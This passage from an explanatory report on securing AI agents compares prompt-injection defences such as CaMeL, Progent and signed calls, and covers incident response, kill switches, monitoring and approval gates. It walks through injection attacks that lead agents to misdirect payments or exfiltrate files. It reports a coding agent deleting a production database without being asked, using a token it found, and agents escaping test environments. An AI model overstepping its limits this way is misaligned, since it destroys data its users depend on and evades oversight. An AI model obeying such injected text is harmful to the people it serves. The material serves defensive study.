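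A practical drawback of this design is that the planning model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the system needed a full description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper describes providing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

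### How much work CaMeL gives up

The main evidence for these systems comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. The agent has an ordinary task, such as summarising a calendar, and a tool returns material in which the testers have hidden an instruction. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task (its utility) and how often it carries out the hidden instruction.

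CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures from CaMeL's developers, also report that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a less favourable rerun. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the share of tasks it completed fell sharply. With the checks off, attacks got through, including 138 of 141 in one category with the model MiMo-v2.5. Most of the protection therefore came from the checks on values, and separating the planning model from the reading model was not enough without them. The paper rates another system, RANDORI, more highly, so a further independent rerun would be useful. Even so, the result suggests that the loss of seven percentage points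 in the original test may not carry over to other models and policies.

With the checks off, two attacks also succeeded in the rerun on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planning model had written a loop that translated whatever was in the file into tool calls, so hidden instructions could determine the agent's actions even though the planning model had never read them.

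CaMeL's own developers have demonstrated two ways to leak information past the labels. The general problem appears in a program that sends a harmless e-mail only if a secret document contains a certain word. The e-mail's arrival tells the recipient that the word is there, but a system that tracks only the copying of data misses this leak because the e-mail includes nothing from the document.

A monitor with access only to tool calls and their results also cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. CaMeL can follow each value because its interpreter carries out the plan, but developers have to rebuild their agent around that interpreter.

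### Progent and permissions written for each task

Progent does not change the agent, and has a language model write a policy for each request. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that e-mail. The e-mail contains a request to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail, looking up the account and posting. After the agent finds that the Slack name is "alice", the next update restricts posting to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending e-mail, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

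The model that updates the policy reads untrusted material too, and hidden text might persuade it to add the mail tool. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if it allows nothing that P did not. Otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions, so between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same. Restricting posts from any recipient to "alice" is a narrowing, while adding the mail tool is an expansion.

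With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to represent a careless user, so these results do not test Progent's guarantee. The low figures show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies, even after reading hostile text. A policy written from the user's request alone and never updated reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

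*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections. The guarantee is only as good as the policy, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Having a model write them reduces the labour, but hostile text in a tool's output may then lead the model to loosen the rules. Both objections apply most strongly where nobody reviews the expansions.

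Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three suites and ran everything three times. They also attacked Progent's policy writer by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
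|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The protection largely held, but the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks than it did without Progent and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The original test found no such loss of utility, most likely because GPT-4o writes better policies than a small model. An organisation that runs everything on its own small model is therefore likely to see legitimate work fail.

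The adapted attack succeeded less often than the standard attack, but this is weak evidence that Progent resists a determined attacker. The milder wording meant to deceive the policy writer probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace suite could not test Progent's security, because the small model ignored the hidden instructions there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools, and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They have not yet tried an attack optimised by computer or one that uses only permitted tools. Their warning about fixed benchmarks applies to all these systems, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it.

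### Signed calls and combined policies

Large organisations have rules at several levels, and a call may pass through several programs before it takes effect. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) addresses both problems. Every agent and tool has its own key. The caller signs the arguments together with the identifier of the policy that governs the call. The receiver checks the signature, confirms that the policy is the right one and applies it. If an attacker changes an argument in transit or substitutes a looser policy, the signature no longer matches.

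Their policy language, MAPL, describes a policy by its allowed resources R, its denied resources D and its constraints C. Two policies combine as

(R₁ ∩ R₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, the stricter of C₁ and C₂).

A call must satisfy both the company's rules and the department's, so a department cannot permit something that the company forbids. If the company limits payments to €5,000 and the accounts department limits them to €2,000, the limit is €2,000.

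A MAPL policy can also require proof that an earlier step took place. Rajagopalan and Rao give the example of a data export that may proceed only with a signed record that the data has been anonymised. The accounts department could use the same mechanism to block a payment to a new account until an employee has signed a record that they checked the account number with the supplier.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. This is weaker evidence than 174 different attacks would provide, because the tests contain only 18 distinct variants of 11 attack patterns and include repetitions across different software frameworks. The two researchers, one of whom works for the security company MACAW, also designed the tests.

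They write that defeating the system requires breaking its cryptography. This is true of forged or altered calls, but a hijacked agent signs with its genuine key, so only the policy can stop it. In their example, such an agent tries to read a file of credentials, and a rule against any path containing the word "credential" blocks it. A file of passwords whose path doesn't contain that word would need another rule.

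### Missing rules and old decisions

Systems handle gaps in a policy differently. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so a forgotten permission interrupts someone's work, and they are likely to report it. When MAPL combines policies, a missing policy adds no constraint. If the accounts department forgot to write its policy, only the company's general limits would apply, and the mistake might go unnoticed until a payment went wrong.

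Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what happens when their strictest monitor lacks some of its policy rules, using a model that obeyed every hidden instruction. They scored harm from 0 to 10 according to the worst action the attacker achieved. Average harm was 0.69 with the complete policy, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%. The values depend on the researchers' severity scale, but they suggest that even a fairly small gap in the policy can undo much of the benefit.

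A complete policy can also fail if the system relies on an old decision. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts with internal tools. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using stored authorisation decisions to call sensitive account-management functions that should need a new check each time. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

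Storing authorisation decisions for reuse generally saves little time. Rajagopalan and Rao measured less than one millisecond for a complete check of a local tool call, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a call to a model or another remote service. Checks that themselves used a language model were the exception, adding 150 to 500 milliseconds. A system that stores a decision should discard it when the arguments, task, policy or taint status changes.

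As with the procurement agent, a new check on every request would help only if the organisation also limited the permission, in this case to the customer and function in the current ticket.

### Permitted actions with false or harmful content

The remaining attacks use actions that the policy rightly allows. Aljumaily and colleagues give the examples of a permitted report that contains false information and an e-mail to a permitted recipient that carries a phishing link. The arguments have the right form and target, and only their meaning is wrong. More argument checks cannot solve this, because the code would have to determine whether the report was true.

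The same problem appeared when they ran two small language models behind their strictest monitor. The attacker succeeded in 2 of 156 attempts with one model and 12 of 156 with the other. All 14 successes came from one task, in which hidden text made the agent misreport a pressure reading. The researchers counted a falsified report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so they may have missed some that were worded differently.

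An attacker can also influence a choice among permitted options. Shi and colleagues mention hidden text that causes a product-comparison agent to favour the attacker's product. They place this outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that only produce misleading text. A false summary can still do harm if the clerk reads it and then makes the payment personally.

The clerk's invoice is harder still, because the user has told the assistant to act on an untrusted document. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a payment directed by a document was one of two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's developers consider it outside the threats they set out to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching wrongly counted this as a successful attack. Four independently built systems left much the same cases unsolved,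 and the paper interprets this as a general limit of tracking information flow.

Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem in the field. Taint tracking can show that the account number came from the e-mail, but not whether the supplier or an attacker wrote the e-mail. The policy can refuse all such payments or hold each one until the clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

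## Containment, monitoring and recovery

A phone call to the supplier would stop the fraud, but the clerk may skip it, or an agent may make a damaging mistake that no attacker planned. Zero trust allows for such failures by assuming that some part of the system is already compromised. In their NIST publication, Rose and colleagues advise organisations to plan as if an attacker were present on their own network. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In practice, this means working out how much damage one hijacked or mistaken agent could do, and then reducing that damage.

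### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which its customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest first-hand account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

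The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found an API token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which Railway's server carried out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

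The volume contained production data. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

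Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered all the deleted data. He explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. Crane wrote before the recovery, so his statement that the backups were gone describes what he could see and use at the time.

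The two accounts also differ on the token. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and each one gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, and says this one had the widest scope because the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the token carried far more authority than its purpose required.

Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake, but only in its dashboard, where a deleted volume remained recoverable for 48 hours. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) records that the company extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident.

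### Boundaries around an agent

Isolated execution means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files, programs and credentials its task needs. The refund agent's code runner is a small example. If PocketOS's agent had worked in an isolated copy of the staging files, it would not have found the domain token. But isolation does not prevent harm through tools the agent is supposed to use. The accounts assistant needs both the supplier database and the payment service, so a false account number can still pass from one to the other.

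Isolation also depends on correct set-up. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how misconfigured test environments let agents reach outside systems in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company combines sandboxing with blocking safeguards and monitoring.

A second boundary blocks outgoing network connections except to listed addresses. This prevents a hijacked agent from sending the supplier list to an unknown server, but data can still leave through any listed service, including the mail server and the model provider. The boundary might not have helped PocketOS either. A developer who wanted the agent to manage test services at Railway would have put Railway's API on the list, and the deletion request went to that same API. Distinguishing a request to restart a test service from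 one to delete a volume requires a gateway that inspects the request's contents as well as its destination address.

Agents also need separation from one another. The Directorate and its partners recommend placing high-risk agents in their own domains and controlling what passes between agents. If agents have separate credentials and storage, an attacker who takes over the agent that reads invoices cannot use the payment agent's token, but could still send the payment agent a false account number. Environments such as staging and production need separate credentials too. A credential valid only in staging would have failed when PocketOS's agent tried to delete a production volume.

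Resource limits cap how much an agent can do. The agencies describe a fault in which agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear subtasks until the growing number of tool calls strains the system. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests several controls that would interrupt such a loop: an iteration cap, a spending ceiling, and a detector for persistent loops. Limits also bound losses. If each payment may be at most €4,800 and the assistant may make ten a day, a hijacked assistant can lose at most €48,000 a day. Such limits would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage.

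Backups need to be kept in a separate location, under credentials that the agent cannot obtain. PocketOS got its data back because Railway's off-site copies met this condition. Backups can restore deleted records, but they cannot undo a leak. They also copy errors, so if the assistant enters a false account number and nobody notices for a month, every backup from that month contains it.

### What the log must contain

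A log for an agent has to connect an effect with the request and the material that led to it. For the clerk's invoice, the entry for the changed bank details might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk | Identifies whose request started the work |
| Agent | Accounts assistant, instance 12 | Separates the assistant's actions from the clerk's own |
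| Inputs | The supplier's e-mail, with its message number | Shows where the new account number came from |
| Proposed call | Change supplier 318's account to the one ending 4471 | Preserves the exact values |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 14, version 7 | Points to the rule that needs correcting |
| Approver | The clerk, at 10:41 | Shows whether a person accepted the change |
| Effect | Database confirms the change at 10:42; old account ended 9026 | Gives staff the value to restore |

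The record of an action's effect should come from the supplier database, not the assistant, because a hijacked or mistaken agent may report something that didn't happen. The agencies recommend independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. They also warn that tools may operate outside what an organisation monitors. In that case, the log contains the call to the tool but not what the tool did.

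The PocketOS incident shows how a log differs from an agent's own account. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about such details because the chatbot supplied some of them itself. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, and the explanation may be plausible without being the real cause. The request that reached Railway's server is much better evidence of what happened, though not of why.

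The agent must not be able to edit the log, since an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise remove the evidence. The agent could also delete evidence by accident, for example while clearing disk space. The Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete audit records. The policy enforcement point can write the entries instead, because every tool call passes through it.

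Organisations can also make changes detectable by chaining entries together. Each entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where H is a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short value that changes if any part of its input changes. Altering one old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so the organisation has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

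The agencies note that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs with much repetition, which makes useful signals hard to find. An organisation could keep the fields in the table for every call and store the full text of inputs separately for a shorter period.

### Handling an incident

Suppose the real supplier rings to ask why it hasn't been paid. By then the log shows that the assistant changed the bank details and released the payment. The assistant is still processing other invoices.

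1. **Detect.** Staff find the entry for the payment and follow it back to the e-mail. They then search for other calls made after any agent read that message.
2. **Suspend the agent.** They stop it from making further calls and prevent it from restarting, but keep its memory and files as evidence.
3. **Revoke its tokens.** This stops anyone who has copied a token, and blocks work that the agent left running. Short-lived tokens help here, since some services accept a signed token until it expires.
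4. **Stop its sub-agents.** These may have their own tokens and continue after their parent stops. The record of who delegated to whom identifies them, provided the system registered them when they started.
5. **Reverse the effects.** Staff restore the old account number, ask the bank to recall the money, and check every other change on the list.

Operators should suspend an agent before revoking its credentials, or at the same time. An agent that loses its token while still running might look for another, as PocketOS's agent did when it ran into a credential problem.

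Commercial products follow a similar sequence. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* describes a kill switch from the security company CrowdStrike that lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent, block it from relaunching and cut off its access to the company network. The product records each step in an audit trail. At launch it stopped agents at a gateway, and CrowdStrike planned to add the ability to stop them on the user's machine later.

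Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop the program around it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for halting research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identifier, which the software running the model checks before producing output. Once someone ends the job, that software rejects its requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the surrounding process may keep running. A script that the agent had already started could go on deleting files.

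Undoing an action is often the slowest step, and sometimes it is impossible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Staff also can't take back a password or customer list sent to an outsider, although they can change the password.

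Restoring old data can create new inconsistencies. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, the payment system kept billing PocketOS's newer customers, who were no longer in the database. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. Frequent copies reduce this problem. Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives the database's record of changes and can restore the database to a chosen moment within the archive period. A volume backup can restore data only to the time of its snapshot, and restoring one removes any newer backups.

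Railway's 48-hour delay also has limits. According to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a deleted volume is frozen until an administrator uses a restoration link sent by e-mail, so the customer's service may still fail in the meantime. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone has read the e-mail. The delay also applies only to deleted volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a database command asked for the same rescue as PocketOS, and a reply described the two as very different scenarios.

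Official procedures for such incidents are at an early stage. In May 2026, NIST staff presented possible additions to the institute's incident-response guide in Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. On the same day, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*.

### Automatic shutdown and shutdown by a person

Stopping an agent involves three delays: noticing the problem, deciding to act, and carrying out the decision. Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to carry out the decision. Business Today reports that in a September 2026 incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. With similar timing, a person could decide to act 18 minutes after the start at the earliest, and the 35 seconds would add little to the total.

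Eighteen minutes is fast enough for some incidents. OpenAI replayed the records of a July incident through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems. This is favourable evidence, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already knew about. At PocketOS, a person would have responded far too late to stop the deletion. Even an automatic shutdown would probably have failed to stop it, because Railway's server could complete the deletion after the agent had stopped. Only a check before the request or a way to undo the deletion would have helped.

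Automatic shutdown removes the delay for a decision, but false alarms then interrupt legitimate work. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. The number of false alarms for each true one is

(1 − p)f / pd.

If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches every dangerous action but also flags one harmless action in 1,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. An automatic system would stop the agent at every alarm. A person could dismiss most of the alarms, but would also get used to dismissing them.

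OpenAI screens activity in stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first stage accepts some false alarms so that it misses less, and AI reviewers then examine what it flags. A random 5% of the activity that passes the first stage also goes to review, to check what that stage misses. Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal use of its coding tool Codex skip the first stage and go straight to the AI reviewers, because the probes used in the first stage are sensitive. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room, how many false alerts led to a shutdown, or any independent test of the system.

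The security company Check Point would choose its response according to the cause, ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports. It wants an immediate automatic stop for an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because people cannot react at machine speed. It considers agents that pursue their assigned task too stubbornly, as PocketOS's agent did, a much more common problem. For those agents it prefers to block the dangerous step and suggest a safe one, since a shutdown can leave a software migration half finished, and users who face too many interruptions look for ways around them. In the company's own experiments, which took place in a research setting, suggesting an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without safeguards. A monitor may not be able to distinguish the two problems at first.

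A reasonable compromise is to automate the steps that are easy to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A company could let software suspend payments for ten minutes on weak evidence, but leave it to a person to end the task or revoke access for a whole department. That person needs clear authority to do so. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide to shut down AI that is built into business software, since a shutdown may also disrupt critical services.

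The stopping mechanism can fail too. Control Room rejects all model requests if its central service is unavailable, so an outage would halt every job connected to it. That may be acceptable in a research lab, but a hospital or a payment company would need a way to continue essential work without the agent.

### How many organisations can intervene in time

A survey of 1,253 cyber security and IT professionals in early 2026 suggests that few organisations can stop an agent before it does harm. Cybersecurity Insiders, which produced the *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) with support from the security company Netskope, asked respondents whether their organisations could prevent a risky action by an AI, such as deleting a code repository. Only 9% said they had controls that could do this, and 24% could stop some actions but not all. Another 35% would see the action only in logs afterwards,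 and 32% could not see agents' actions at all.

The report summarises this by saying that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after the event. That figure is too high, because it includes the 24% who can block some actions in advance. Some of the others may have little to block. In answer to another question, 34% said they used autonomous agents only in experiments or sandboxes, and 10% said they prohibited them.

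Cybersecurity Insiders drew respondents from defined groups (stratified sampling) and reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which covers only chance variation. The report doesn't explain how Cybersecurity Insiders recruited respondents, and nobody tested whether the controls they described worked. Netskope also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells real-time security for AI systems and the report recommends blocking actions as they happen. The 9% figure is therefore better read as a rough sign that such controls are uncommon than as a measurement of how many work.

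The survey also found that organizations can adopt zero trust without covering their agents. 62% of respondents applied its principles to AI security in some form, but 65% said their existing zero-trust controls could not secure non-human identities, the accounts and keys that agents and other programs use.

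## What a human approval step requires

A policy that checks tool calls can return ASK instead of ALLOW, in which case the enforcement point holds the call at an approval gate until a person decides. The gate's designer must decide what triggers a request, who may answer it, what that person sees, how long they have, what happens if nobody answers, and how the system ties the answer to one exact action. A mistake in any of these can let an attacker receive the payment for a supplier's invoice even though a person clicked "approve".

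### What triggers a request

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would be costly. Their examples are system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. The clerk's invoice shows how much depends on the choice of trigger:

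| Trigger | What the reviewer gets to judge | What slips past |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Each call, including the change of bank details | Nothing avoids the gate, but the dangerous request arrives among many harmless ones |
| Severity | Any payment above €1,000 | Five payments of €960, or a change of bank details, which moves no money by itself |
| Irreversibility | The payment, because the bank may be unable to return it | The change of bank details, because staff can restore the old number |
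| Untrusted input | The change of bank details, because the number came from an e-mail | Sources that nobody labelled as untrusted, and mistakes without an attacker, such as the PocketOS deletion |
| Unusual behaviour | The first payment to a new account | Fraud that looks like ordinary business, such as a slightly inflated invoice |

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would be risky. The assistant would change the bank details without asking, because they can be changed back, and the reviewer would then see a payment "to the account on file", which by then is the attacker's. The accounts department should therefore require approval for changes to where money goes as well as for payments. Attackers can also target the trigger itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists twelve attacks on approval steps, one of which splits a large action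 into parts that each stay below the threshold.

Some products let an agent act inside a sandbox without approval and ask only when an action would cross the boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 deployed agent systems, including the coding agent Codex, which works this way. The paper cites Anthropic's figure that this approach cut prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code, by 84%. The accounts assistant would benefit less, because most of its work takes place in systems outside any sandbox.

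Microsoft's Agent Framework also supports escalation when the agent's confidence falls below a set level. This may catch some ordinary mistakes, but a hijacked agent's confidence can stay above that level even when it is about to pay the attacker.

### Single calls, batches, plans and standing rules

A reviewer who approves a single call can check its tool, target and values, but may miss how it relates to earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file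 name is unremarkable. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, because only the file's history reveals the problem.

Batching lets the reviewer see several related actions together. A list of twelve payments shows the total and makes it easier to notice that two suppliers have the same account number. But one wrong account number is easy to overlook among twelve, and a reviewer who wants eleven of the payments to go out today may also approve the twelfth unless the screen lets them remove it.

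A reviewer can judge from a plan whether the steps belong to the task, but cannot check values that the agent has yet to find, such as the account number in an unread email. The coding agent Devin deals with this by asking for approval of its plan and again of the finished code changes. This works because developers can inspect a code change before it takes effect. The accounts department would need a similar second check once the payment details are final.

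A standing rule approves actions that nobody has proposed yet. The reviewer can judge whether the company should pay Northmill in general, but not next month's amount or account number. Wang and colleagues found that deployed systems most often reduced prompts with an "always allow" button. They consider this the worst method for long-term security because each click adds to the agent's permissions and users rarely revoke them.

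*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a narrower standing rule called a mandate. The human approver signs a statement that names one agent's key, the services it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that still need fresh approval, and an expiry date. A mandate to pay Northmill up to €5,000 a month, only to the account ending 9026, would block the fraud, but a mandate simply to "pay Northmill" would allow it.

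### Two requests for the same payment

Suppose the assistant has already changed Northmill's bank details and now wants to pay the invoice. A poor request might look like this:

> The accounts assistant has checked Northmill's invoice and is ready to complete it. All details match. Approve, or always approve?

The agent wrote the text of this approval request. The details match because the agent copied the attacker's account number into the record before comparing the two. The request omits the amount and the account number, and it has no button for refusing.

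A good request for the same payment would give the reviewer something to check:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €4,800 to Northmill for invoice 2291 |
| Account | Ends 4471. The company has never paid this account. |
| Recent change | The accounts assistant replaced the account ending 9026 today at 10:42. |
| Source of the number | An e-mail received today at 09:15. Nobody has confirmed the number with Northmill. |
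| Original request | "Deal with Northmill's latest e-mail about the unpaid invoice." |
| Effect | €4,800 leaves the company's account, and the bank may be unable to recover it. |
| Choices | Reject, hold while I phone Northmill, or approve this payment once |
| No answer | The payment stays on hold. This request expires at 17:00. |

All of this comes from the company's own systems. The enforcement point has the exact arguments of the call, the supplier database has the old account number, and taint tracking shows where the new one came from. Fixed code puts these details into sentences, so hidden text in the e-mail cannot change the wording.

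Kodathala and colleagues show why this matters with an agent that has to e-mail a report to its user's boss. The agent is compromised and adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. Its own description omits the blind copy but is otherwise accurate, while a screen generated from the actual call lists both recipients. The researchers would still let the agent explain the action, but in a separate box marked as untrusted.

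*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends other useful elements, including a colour that shows how easily the action can be undone and a button for changing the values before approval. It also suggests an expandable panel with the agent's reasons for the action. A hijacked agent could use that panel to argue the attacker's case, so the panel needs the same warning.

The quoted request follows Hossain and colleagues' design principle of showing the user's original restriction word for word. The sentence about the recent change follows their principle of stating the combined effect of the pending action and the steps that led to it. In the auditor example, their screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer must then compare this with the instruction to send totals only. Each statement links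 to the logged events behind it, and the screen marks any missing evidence.

In an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, those using this screen approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the same facts as a chronological log (24.2% versus 32.5%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

Most deployed products show much less. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's Actions and the agent Manus ask for permission with almost no context, while Claude Code by default shows the raw command. A programmer can often judge a raw command, but an accounts clerk usually can't.

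### Deadlines and silence

The reviewer needs enough time to check something outside the screen. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the consequence screen and 16 seconds with a conventional prompt. Phoning Northmill could take ten minutes, or until the next day if nobody answers. An approval request that expires after one minute would therefore push the reviewer to guess.

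If nobody responds, a payment awaiting approval should stay on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling users that the agent pauses in this case, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and escalate to a person whenever a situation is uncertain. But waiting can do harm. If an agent asks to disconnect an infected computer at three in the morning, an attacker can keep using the computer until someone approves the request. The organisation could name a deputy for such cases, or automate the step if it is easy to undo.

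### Tying the approval to one action

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect against a compromised agent. The agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that takes place.

A "yes" typed in the agent's chat window doesn't show that the agent's owner approved an action if anyone else can write there. In one red-team study, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner. A safer approval step sends the request to a separate program or device that the agent can't control, and accepts answers only from there.

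For the second condition they draw on European payment rules. When someone authorises a remote payment, the authentication code has to be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer has to see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. An agent's approval gate can do the same with a fingerprint of the call,

h = H(Δ),

where Δ is a complete description of the action in standard form and H is a cryptographic hash function, as in the log. The reviewer's device signs h together with an expiry time and a number that is valid only once. Before the payment service runs an action Δ′, the gate checks that

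H(Δ′) = h,

that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before. If the agent alters one digit of the account number after the approval, the fingerprints differ and the payment fails.

The fingerprint protects only what Δ contains. If Δ contains only the instruction "pay Northmill's account on file", someone could change the record between the approval and the payment, and the fingerprint would still match. Δ must therefore contain the account number. For the same reason, approval to send a file should include a fingerprint of its contents as well as its name. Kodathala and colleagues mention a related fault in which a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file, led to a different location from the one shown in the approval dialog.

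### Separation of duties and second approvers

Separation of duties means that one person cannot both start and approve a sensitive action. The clerk who asked the assistant to process the invoice wants to finish the job, and a dishonest clerk might have arranged the false invoice, so a colleague not involved with the invoice is a better approver for a new bank account.

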